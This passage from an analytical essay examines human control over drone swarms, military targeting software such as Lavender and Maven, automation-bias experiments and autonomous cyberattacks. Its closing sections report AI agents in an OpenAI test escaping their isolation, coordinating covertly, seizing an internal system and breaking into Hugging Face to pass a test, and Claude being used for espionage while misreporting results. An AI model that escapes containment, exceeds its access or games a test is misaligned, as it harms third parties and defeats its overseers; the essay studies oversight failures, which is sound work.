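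*Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026), from the Polish technology site CHIP, appears to describe the same test and reports that the drones carried live munitions. It also reports that with Auterion's software each drone, like the Bumblebee, will try to finish its task even if it loses contact with the operator. One person could probably have judged three attacks on three tanks.

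In June 2026 the American company Swarm Aero (2026) announced that one operator had used its software in a US Navy exercise at Key West to run an entire attack, from finding a target to assessing the damage. Its chief executive spoke of operations with "dozens" of machines. The company lists among its results seven "unique platforms", which could mean seven vehicles or seven types, and three hits from three live shots. A weapon that hits only half the time would still hit with all three shots one time in eight. The company also says that operators can use the software after a few hours' exposure, which suggests that it is easy to steer with, but learning to recognise a wrong target takes longer.

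The British Army has started more modestly, completing eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones, according to Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Dstl names surveillance and reconnaissance as typical tasks. An operator can safely leave a surveillance drone alone for longer than an armed one, because going to the wrong barn wastes a few minutes, while bombing it could kill people. Surveillance trials are a sensible way to learn how many drones a person can steer, but the number will not apply to attacks.

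### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon's largest attempt to put many machines under one person is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns a person's order into detailed instructions for a mixed group of air, land and sea vehicles. It is the subject of the $100 million prize competition for swarms that take spoken orders. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, opened the competition with the navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In the launch statement from DIU (2026), the group's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, asked for software that people can command in plain language instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

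Donovan also said the human is the "ethical decision maker" and must always understand what the machines are doing and why. In the same statement, he said he wanted to act at greater speed and tempo to overwhelm opponents. These two aims conflict if commanders use the time the software saves to attack faster.

The guidance for companies, which Breaking Defense quotes, calls for software that keeps working when the radio link comes and goes. Displays must show accurately whether the operator can still reach the machines, "preventing false assumptions of control". This requirement is valuable because an operator who knows that six drones are out of contact can at least warn friendly troops to keep clear, but she still can't stop the drones.

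Orders in plain language can leave important decisions to the software. In one sample order from the guidance, the machines must hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A soldier would understand this, but the software has to determine what counts as a threat, and the order does not specify what the machines should do when one appears. If a civilian bus crosses the line and a drone attacks it, the operator can truthfully say she never ordered the attack. As with the rules for an automatic Aegis launch, whoever defined "threat" beforehand may have had more influence on the attack than she did.

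The competition has five phases, starting with software alone and ending with live demonstrations that cover what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination", DroneDJ (2026) reported. Breaking Defense expected them to run in sequence over about six months. On November 19, ten months after launching the competition, the department announced progress but said it would publish the results only after the competition ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

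Evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Workload is worth measuring, but a company can reduce it by showing the operator less information. A better test of control would mix a few wrong targets, such as an ambulance or a friendly truck, in with the right ones and count how many attacks on them the operator stops, first with a clear radio link and then under jamming.

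### Whether better software solves the problem

Engineers can reasonably reply that all these limits are temporary. Software that handles more problems by itself lengthens the neglect time, and better displays shorten each intervention. In the quiet example, doubling the neglect time to 570 seconds raises the fan-out from 20 to 39. Commanding robots in groups lets one person supervise even more machines. The OFFSET commander had far more robots than the one to twelve aircraft that people managed in the earlier simulations Cummings and Mitchell cite.

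But neglect time always depends on the standard of performance. A drone may fly for an hour without hitting a tree or running out of battery, but choose the wrong target in the first minute. Its neglect time is then an hour for flying and less than a minute for choosing targets. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood base their equation on activity time, the time a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. They recognised that people may not want to leave a robot alone for all of that time.

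A targeting mistake is also harder to notice than a navigation problem. A robot that stops at a tree is obviously in trouble, but Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that is doing well by the usual measure, because it is moving quickly towards its goal, even though it is heading into a dead end. A drone flying smoothly towards the wrong truck can look just as successful, so the supervisor may see no reason to check it. This is worrying because even in the simulation, where the drones' problems were easier to see, most of the waiting came from problems that nobody had noticed.

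Suppose that each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes on average, and that a person needs 40 seconds to compare the picture with other reports. If she spends 70 per cent of her time on these checks, she can judge the targets of ten drones. Better flying software does not change this number. A display that puts all the reports side by side might improve control by cutting the 40 seconds to 20, which would let her handle 21 drones.

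The software could also let her supervise 21 drones by attacking the targets it identifies with the most confidence, say half of them, and asking her only about the rest. No person would then judge those attacks, and she would miss the software's high-confidence mistakes, such as identifying every tractor as an armoured vehicle after fresh snow. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms mainly in disaster relief, points out that software has already filtered, scored and ranked what operators see on their displays. He also discusses systems that estimate an operator's mental load, for instance from brain signals, and take over tasks when it gets too high. This helps when the tasks are steering and battery checks, but if they include choosing targets, the machine takes over that choice when the fighting is most confusing.

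With a hundred drones like those in the example, a new possible target would appear every six seconds, but the supervisor would still need 40 seconds to judge each one. Software may eventually identify some targets more reliably than a tired person can. A commander could then have good reasons to let it choose, but they would come from tests of the software rather than from the presence of a supervisor.

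## What a human approval is worth under time pressure

A supervisor who needs 40 seconds to judge a target but gets a new one every six seconds can approve them all only if she stops judging them. The same can happen in offices far from the front, where staff use decision-support systems to pick targets for aircraft and missiles. A human is formally in the loop there, but the worth of that person's approval depends on how many wrong proposals they reject.

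### From data to strike

Software might propose a warehouse as a weapons store after searching satellite pictures, drone video, phone records and old reports on the area for patterns found at known weapons stores. Such patterns might include lorries that arrive at night and phones that also turn up near a militia's headquarters. If the match is close enough, the warehouse becomes a candidate. A person has already influenced the result by deciding how close the match must be.

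The software then ranks the candidates, for instance by military value and by how likely the match is to be correct. Staff usually start at the top, so the ranking determines what they look at while they are fresh and what they never reach. An analyst opens the file on the warehouse, sees a picture, a score and a short summary, and judges whether the building is a weapons store. A lawyer considers whether the military gain justifies the danger to civilians. A commander approves the attack, and an aircraft drops the bomb hours or days later.

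Three people have now agreed to the attack, but they may have made only one check between them. Suppose the warehouse is a bakery, the lorries deliver flour, and the phones belong to bakers who live near the headquarters. If the file doesn't mention a bakery, the lawyer may weigh the danger to civilians carefully and still get it wrong, because she thinks no civilians are there. As in the friendly-fire cases, adding people helps only if one of them has independent evidence, such as a new picture taken in the morning when customers are queuing outside.

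### A thousand proposals a day

All the numbers in this example are invented. A system proposes 1,000 targets a day, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers who spend 20 seconds on each proposal catch 20 per cent of the errors, and those who spend ten minutes catch 80 per cent. Reviewers could also spend ten minutes on each of the 200 proposals where civilians are most likely to be nearby and 20 seconds on each of the rest. In the table, those 200 contain half of the errors.

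| Time for each proposal (invented figures) | Person-hours a day | Errors stopped | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 minutes for 200, 20 seconds for 800 | 38 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 80 | 20 |

One person can do the quick review of 1,000 proposals in a working day, but the slow review would take about 21 people. A commander who has one reviewer and wants all 1,000 answers by evening has in effect accepted 80 wrong attacks, whether or not he realises it. He could instead give her ten minutes for each proposal, but she would then review only 48 in eight hours. About five of those would be wrong, and she would approve one of them.

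The 20-second review still has some value because it stops one error per 17 minutes of work, compared with about two hours for the slow review. Extra time only helps if the reviewer has something to check. She will not discover that a supposed warehouse is a bakery by studying the same picture and summary for ten minutes, but she might within half a minute of getting a new picture.

A quota can weaken even a good review. Suppose the commander wants 900 approved targets a day. The slow reviewers reject 80 of the 100 wrong proposals and, by mistake, 90 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 830 approvals, so they have to approve 70 of the proposals they rejected. If they can't tell which of their 170 rejections were mistakes, about 33 of those 70 will be wrong. The number of wrong approvals then rises from 20 to about 53, even though nobody told the reviewers to be careless.

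Software's good track record can also weaken human review. If 99 per cent of its proposals are right, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each will see an error about every half hour. At 99.9 per cent, she will see one about once in a working day, and it is hard to keep looking for something so rare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people missed more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The more accurate software may still be the better choice, since it makes fewer errors. But a commander shouldn't assume that the reviewer will catch the same share of them as she would with less accurate software.

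### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment on it, which tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They then received advice, some of it wrong, that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

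People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people more trusting of AI, though the differences are modest. The measure also includes people who corrected a mistake after good advice, which is not bias. Confidence also mattered, as people who had got every practice picture right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

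Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier pictures, where people could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. If we count only trials with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

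Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers who took the test three years after the public did, when more people had used AI. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to take advice, although the adjustment for practice scores should remove some of that effect.

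The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 44 per cent of trials and the public in about 45 per cent. These figures may be misleading as evidence that distrust is a much bigger problem than excessive trust. The number of trials is about what we would expect if the researchers counted every easy picture that came with AI advice. If so, the 44 per cent includes many cadets whose first answer was already right and who therefore had nothing to change.

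A third experiment produced far more deference. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 people at a university and 423 online. Each participant saw eight pictures, marked as showing either enemies or civilians, for about two thirds of a second each. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer at random, and the participant then decided whether to fire a missile.

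When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the first test and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent and from 65 to 41 per cent. They changed their answers even though the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's introduction had included a warning that it could be wrong. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. A plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box changed people's minds 65 per cent of the time.

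These rates are not directly comparable with the cadets', because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement, but the gap is probably too large for that alone to explain. The cadets could compare the aircraft's tail with the guide. Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked, but they had only their memory of a picture, so thinking gave them no new evidence. This supports the point about the bakery, that time is of little use without something to check.

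People seem more wary when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military decisions, nobody with a robot adviser described following it blindly, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals, though one participant called the robot useful for intelligence. Targeting software mostly produces factual claims, such as that a building is a weapons store, and people may be less careful with those. People may also fail to notice, or admit, how much they rely on advice.

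None of these tasks is much like real targeting, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge about their own. Real staff have training, colleagues and other sources, which should help them catch errors. But they also have superiors who want results, and their software may be right for weeks at a time, so they have less reason to be suspicious than the participants, who were given a large share of wrong advice. Error rates in a real headquarters could therefore be higher or lower, and it would be a mistake to put 8 or 58 per cent into the table above.

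The experiments tested whether people follow a wrong recommendation, but not whether they miss a problem because the software gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure this second kind of mistake, which is also important. None of the experiments followed reviewers who had used one system for months. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a set of experiments outside the military, found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they lost access to it. A reviewer with long experience of a system may therefore be less independent of it than a newcomer.

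### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known claims about rushed approvals concern two Israeli systems, Gospel, which proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender, which deals with people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call with six Israeli intelligence officers about the army's use of Lavender in Gaza. They said it scored people on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

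The officers said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man. This check would not catch a man marked by mistake, such as a teacher with the same name as a militant. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list and the reviewers caught none of the errors, about 3,700 people would have been on it wrongly.

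The army denied the central claims, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts the database exists and people approved the attacks, but the accounts differ on whether those people made a real check.

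Kahn and colleagues side partly with the army. In a footnote based on later Washington Post reporting, they call the claim about approvals within seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. This brief judgment, in a paper about something else, doesn't refute an officer's account of his own work. Some units may have taken much longer than others.

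Their point about confidence is important even if Abraham's sources are right. If a commander lowers the score at which a person counts as a suspect, the list gets longer, and the evidence for the added names is weaker. Abraham's sources said the number of suspects did change with this threshold. An analyst who approves a name may not know that it would have fallen below the threshold last week. The commander who changed the threshold is in the same position as the officer who writes the rules for Aegis, except that here an analyst also approves the name.

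Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli army until January 2023, said that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system, Gospel, produced 100 a day. The army's own description of Gospel lists as a goal a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification. A perfect match could mean that the software is excellent or that the analysts approve everything. The army has not published how long reviews took or how many proposals analysts rejected, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

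### Maven and the first day of the war with Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones and other sources, uses computer vision to pick out possible targets, and lets staff plan a strike in the same program. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, this cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, about twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

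That is an impressive saving, and most of those 2,000 people were probably not checking targets. But some may have caught mistakes while doing other work. A person copying coordinates from one map to another might notice that the second map shows a school there. If software copies the coordinates, nobody will make that check unless someone is assigned to it.

American staff used Maven heavily in the 2026 war with Iran. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped them identify the most important targets and choose weapons. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

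Accounts differ on how many of these targets AI proposed. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a point of interest becomes a target when a person approves it. The difference depends on how much work that person does before approving it.

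The rate of strikes does not show how long that work took, because planners can review a target weeks before an aircraft attacks it. The United States and Israel began the war, so they had some choice about when to start. A headquarters preparing an attack can often ask for another hour, unlike a crew with a missile coming at it. In one 40-hour week, 25 people could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets. If reviewers had less time than that, the cause was a decision about the schedule or the staff.

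### The school in Minab

On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most detailed count is the final figure of 156 dead that the city's general prosecutor gave in April, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. They were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, the unborn child of one of the teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg's investigation put the number of children at 123. Iranian state media have given a higher figure of 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

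The school building had once been inside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a wall separated it from the base, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school also had its own website. The Washington Post (2026) found that satellite pictures showed separate entrances from about the same time, and that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. A reviewer who looked for independent evidence could probably have found some within minutes.

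An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, the analyst's warning went into a system not connected to the main targeting database, so it did not reach the people who prepared the strike. Semafor wrote in March that reviewers who had only the outdated information, and did not compare old satellite pictures with new ones, would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military. More time to review the same file might not have prevented the strike on the school.

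The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its report. Officials described the findings to Bloomberg, and Hindustan Times summarises them. The order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets, and the department had cut its civilian-protection staff. Some people at US Central Command also relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

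If the officials are right, AI played a limited role, and staff missed a problem because they thought the software would have warned them. The experiments could not test this kind of mistake. There is no public evidence that AI picked the school as a target or mistook it for a barracks. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* notes that American officials had been developing targets in Iran for years, so people may have listed the site long before the war, when it was still part of the base. In March, Semafor's sources blamed humans rather than AI.

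Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab. Ignoring a computer's warning is almost the opposite of trusting it too much. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared on so many files that staff dismissed them as routine, while expecting Maven to catch anything serious. They could also describe different people. The remedies differ, since people who trust software too much need a reason to doubt it, while people who dismiss its alerts need fewer alerts or more time.

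The full report might settle this. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. In mid-October a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on, while others said it had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Defence bills in both houses of Congress contain provisions to force its release. Until the report is released, the claim about AI rests on anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame software, or the people who used it, for the effects of a schedule their superiors set.

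### Whether the software leaves more time for checking

People who defend these systems can use Minab as an argument for more software. A program could compare every target with public maps, school websites and recent satellite pictures, applying the same checks to the thousandth target as to the first. A small staff could not do that by hand for a list that grew by hundreds of locations in a few weeks. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir has since built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would disqualify it. Such tools could be useful even if imperfect, provided that somebody acts on what they find.

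The defenders also argue that automation frees people to check. That depends on how commanders use the time saved. Suppose a targeting staff has 200 person-hours a day and spends three hours preparing each target's file and one hour checking it, so it finishes 50 targets a day. Software then cuts the preparation to ten minutes. If the commander still wants 50 targets a day, the staff can spend almost four hours checking each one, but if she wants 1,000, it has only two minutes for each.

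A commander may have good reasons to want more targets, such as missile launchers that would otherwise fire at a city. But more attacks can mean more mistakes even when the error rate falls. If the software halves the share of wrong targets while the number of attacks rises twentyfold, there will be ten times as many wrong attacks. A fair comparison therefore has to include the total number of civilians harmed and what the attacks achieved, as well as the error rate.

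Most of the data for such a comparison would be easy to collect. The software can record how long a reviewer had a file open, whether she looked at anything outside it, and whether she approved the target. Teams that assess the damage can record what was really there. The units compared, with and without the software, should attack similar kinds of target, since a unit that only strikes ships at sea will look careful whatever tools it uses.

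If reviewers reject only 1 per cent of proposals, the software may be nearly always right or the reviewers may have stopped looking. The rejection rate alone would not show which. Headquarters could find out by planting mistakes among the proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch, as it could with drone operators. It could run this test in exercises, giving reviewers 20 seconds, two minutes and ten minutes per target, and publish the results without revealing any real targets.

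## Cyber operations that run faster than their operators

People defending a computer network usually have less time to decide than staff planning a strike on a fixed target such as a warehouse, who can often take another hour. A network attack arrives almost instantly, and a program can finish one step and start the next in under a second. Companies and armies therefore let software block many attacks without asking anyone, as antivirus programs have done on home computers for decades. Programs that carry out whole attacks with little human help are newer, and people still argue about whether a defender's software should ever strike back by itself.

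### What defensive and attacking software does alone

If a clerk's computer at a hospital starts opening thousands of patient records at three in the morning, defensive software can detect this by comparing it with what the computer normally does. The software can then isolate the computer by cutting its network connections, and repair the damage by restoring files from a copy or installing a patch, which closes the flaw the attacker used.

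The attacker may be using an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a series of steps towards a goal. The agent surveys the hospital's network for weak points, enters through one of them, moves to the computers that hold something valuable, and, for instance, copies or deletes data there. Each step depends on what the agent found in the one before, so a person who approves the survey can't know what the agent will do an hour later.

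Even a low rate of false alarms adds up. If the hospital has 10,000 computers and the software wrongly suspects one in a thousand each day, it will cut off about 300 healthy computers a month, when there may be only one real intruder in that time. Losing an office laptop delays someone by a few minutes, but a patient could die if the software wrongly isolates a monitor in intensive care. The hospital might reasonably let the software isolate laptops by itself and require a person's approval for monitors.

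Defensive software can also fail on many computers at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. A shared flaw could similarly make 200 drones attack tractors on one snowy day.

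### Seconds to attack, hours to respond

*Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, collects recent figures from security companies and other organisations.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Fastest recorded spread from the first computer to another | 27 seconds |
| An agent changes tactics after a defence blocks it | 29 seconds |
| An agent completes an attack on an Amazon decoy system | 12 min 42 s |
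| A Dutch security institute detects an intrusion by agents | 19 minutes |
| The institute prepares its first response | 19 hours |
| The institute contains the attack | 9 more hours |
| Organisations fully patch a flaw that attackers already use (median) | 43 days |

CrowdStrike estimates that an agent can issue about 1,500 commands an hour, while a person issues a few dozen. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each command could check 180 an hour, so a single agent would need more than eight reviewers. Most commands are trivial, so software could pick out the few important ones for review, but this has the same drawback as drone operators' filtered displays.

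The fastest cases are extreme, and many of these figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. The Dutch case is more useful because it separates the stages of the response. Detection took about 1 per cent of the 28 hours, so instant detection would have made little difference, but automatic isolation might have helped much more.

Preparation can also help. According to PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond*, many attacks by agents still succeed through basic security gaps, and they can leave noticeable bursts of activity. An organisation that closes a known gap in advance doesn't have to rush to close it once an agent starts looking for it.

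### NotPetya and the copies nobody could recall

An attacker who wants to fly 1,000 drones over a city has to buy all of them, but can copy a program 1,000 times for almost nothing, and some programs copy themselves. It is therefore easier to launch an attack that is both fast and large over a network than in the air.

On June 27, 2017, hackers hid a program now called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian tax software. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but paying did not restore them. NotPetya spread from computer to computer without further instructions. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that it took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. It spread to other countries through the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers,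 and the Russian oil company Rosneft also reported an attack. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

NotPetya contained little or no artificial intelligence. People chose where to release it and wrote the rules by which it spread, so they were in much the same position as soldiers who lay mines without knowing who will step on them. But a minefield stays in place and a missile runs out of fuel, while NotPetya could keep spreading as long as it found vulnerable computers.

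Stopping such a program after its release is mostly a matter of luck. A month before NotPetya, a self-copying program called WannaCry spread around the world until a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address he found in its code. WannaCry checked that address before spreading, and most copies stopped once the address existed. NotPetya had no comparable kill switch. Even a working kill switch cannot stop a copy on a disconnected computer or restore files already destroyed.

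The attackers behind NotPetya also did not identify themselves. About eight months later, the American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military. Russia denied responsibility. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but none has stood trial.

### Programs that find and repair flaws

Defenders can use the same speed to find flaws before attackers do. DARPA tested this in its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. Seven computer systems competed for 96 rounds without human help. Each had to find flaws in a set of programs, patch its own copies and show that it could exploit the flaws in its rivals' copies. Patching a program took it out of service for a round and reduced the system's score, so leaving a flaw open was sometimes better. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against teams of human hackers and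 came last.

All this took place on a simplified operating system that DARPA had built for the contest. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. Teams had to build "fully autonomous" systems that used language models to find and patch the flaws, according to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws in the August 2025 final. They patched 43, which is 68 per cent of all the planted flaws and 80 per cent of those they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Their 11 patches for these flaws were all for programs written in Java, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage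 Presentation*. They produced none for the six flaws in programs written in C, a language common in operating systems.

The average patch took 45 minutes and the average task cost $152, but a "task" could be just one step, such as proving that a flaw exists. The whole final cost $359,000 in computing and model use, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws. That is still cheap for a serious flaw in software that hospitals or power companies use.

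Writing a patch in 45 minutes shortens only one part of a repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* cites a health-research official who said that patching a flaw takes 491 days on average in health care and 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Much of that time passes after someone has written the patch, because a hospital has to test it and find a time to restart its equipment. If software writes a patch in 45 minutes and a programmer would have needed a week, the health-care average falls from 491 days to about 484.

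After the final, DARPA paid the finalists to use their systems on important real-world software. They had found 83 more flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The agency also tracked how the teams worked with the software's maintainers, who usually decide whether to accept a patch. Human review therefore returned once the systems left the competition. Reviewing patches at this point seems sensible, since a bad one can break a program for millions of users.

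### A few human decisions in a long attack

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its model Claude to spy on about thirty companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded.

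The people chose the targets. They also approved the step from surveying a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of which data to take. In one example from Anthropic's full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. There was a human in the loop at the main steps, but nobody approved the many actions between them. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first published the figure as thousands per second and corrected it the next day.)

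Four to six decisions are probably enough to make the operators responsible for the spying, since they picked the victims and knew what they were doing. But their approvals may not have been good checks, because they were reading Claude's own reports, and Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret. Believing such a report wastes a spy's time, but an officer who believes a false report that a power station serves only a barracks might cut off power to a hospital.

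Outsiders can't check the 80 to 90 per cent figure, because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. Anthropic also sees only what people do with its own model. But later reports from other companies point the same way. CrowdStrike found four previously unknown groups that used Claude's programming tool in attacks between May and August 2026, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*. In one campaign, one agent chose the tasks and another carried them out, and the attackers got into at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina.

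In November 2026 Google reported the first attackers it had seen automate both finding and exploiting flaws, with no person directing each step. *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (Khaama Press, 2026) reports that Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said the methods were not necessarily new but the speed and scale were. He also said that defenders need AI agents of their own. Google has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells such tools, but it is hard to see how people alone could keep up with 1,500 commands an hour.

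Tests measure the models' abilities under more controlled conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The network had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the test showed what a model could do to a weakly defended network. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, and OpenAI (2026) said the incident implied that the abilities seen in such tests also apply in the real world.

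### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Many agents got out, and between July 11 and 13, 2026, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people. They were apparently looking for ways to pass the test, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to break in.

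METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. A person who spent 20 seconds on each item would need almost ten working weeks to review them all. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable".

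Hugging Face, the victim, also depended on AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff used a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but safety filters blocked their requests because the filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran a freely available model on their own computers. If investigators need AI to reconstruct an attack, its mistakes can affect whom they blame.

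Speed alone does not explain why nobody stopped the agents. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to similar activity, and on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required |
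| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system and shut it down |
| July 7 | The tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, said there was "no human in the loop", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). That is true of the agents' individual actions, but two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were communicating through a system meant for something else. They had enough time to decide whether to stop the test, and they let it continue. As at Port Shuaiba, people could have prevented the harm days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks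 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report in similar terms.

OpenAI also had software to monitor the reasoning that models write down as they work, but was not using it on these tests. The company says the current version would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after it knew what to look for.

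OpenAI accepted responsibility in general terms, writing that "this incident should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, but it did not name anyone who had made a wrong decision. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between July 7 and 13. METR gives June 26 as the formal start, but says OpenAI's investigation process was out of scope. The public therefore knows much more about what the agents wrote to each other than about why the staff let them continue.

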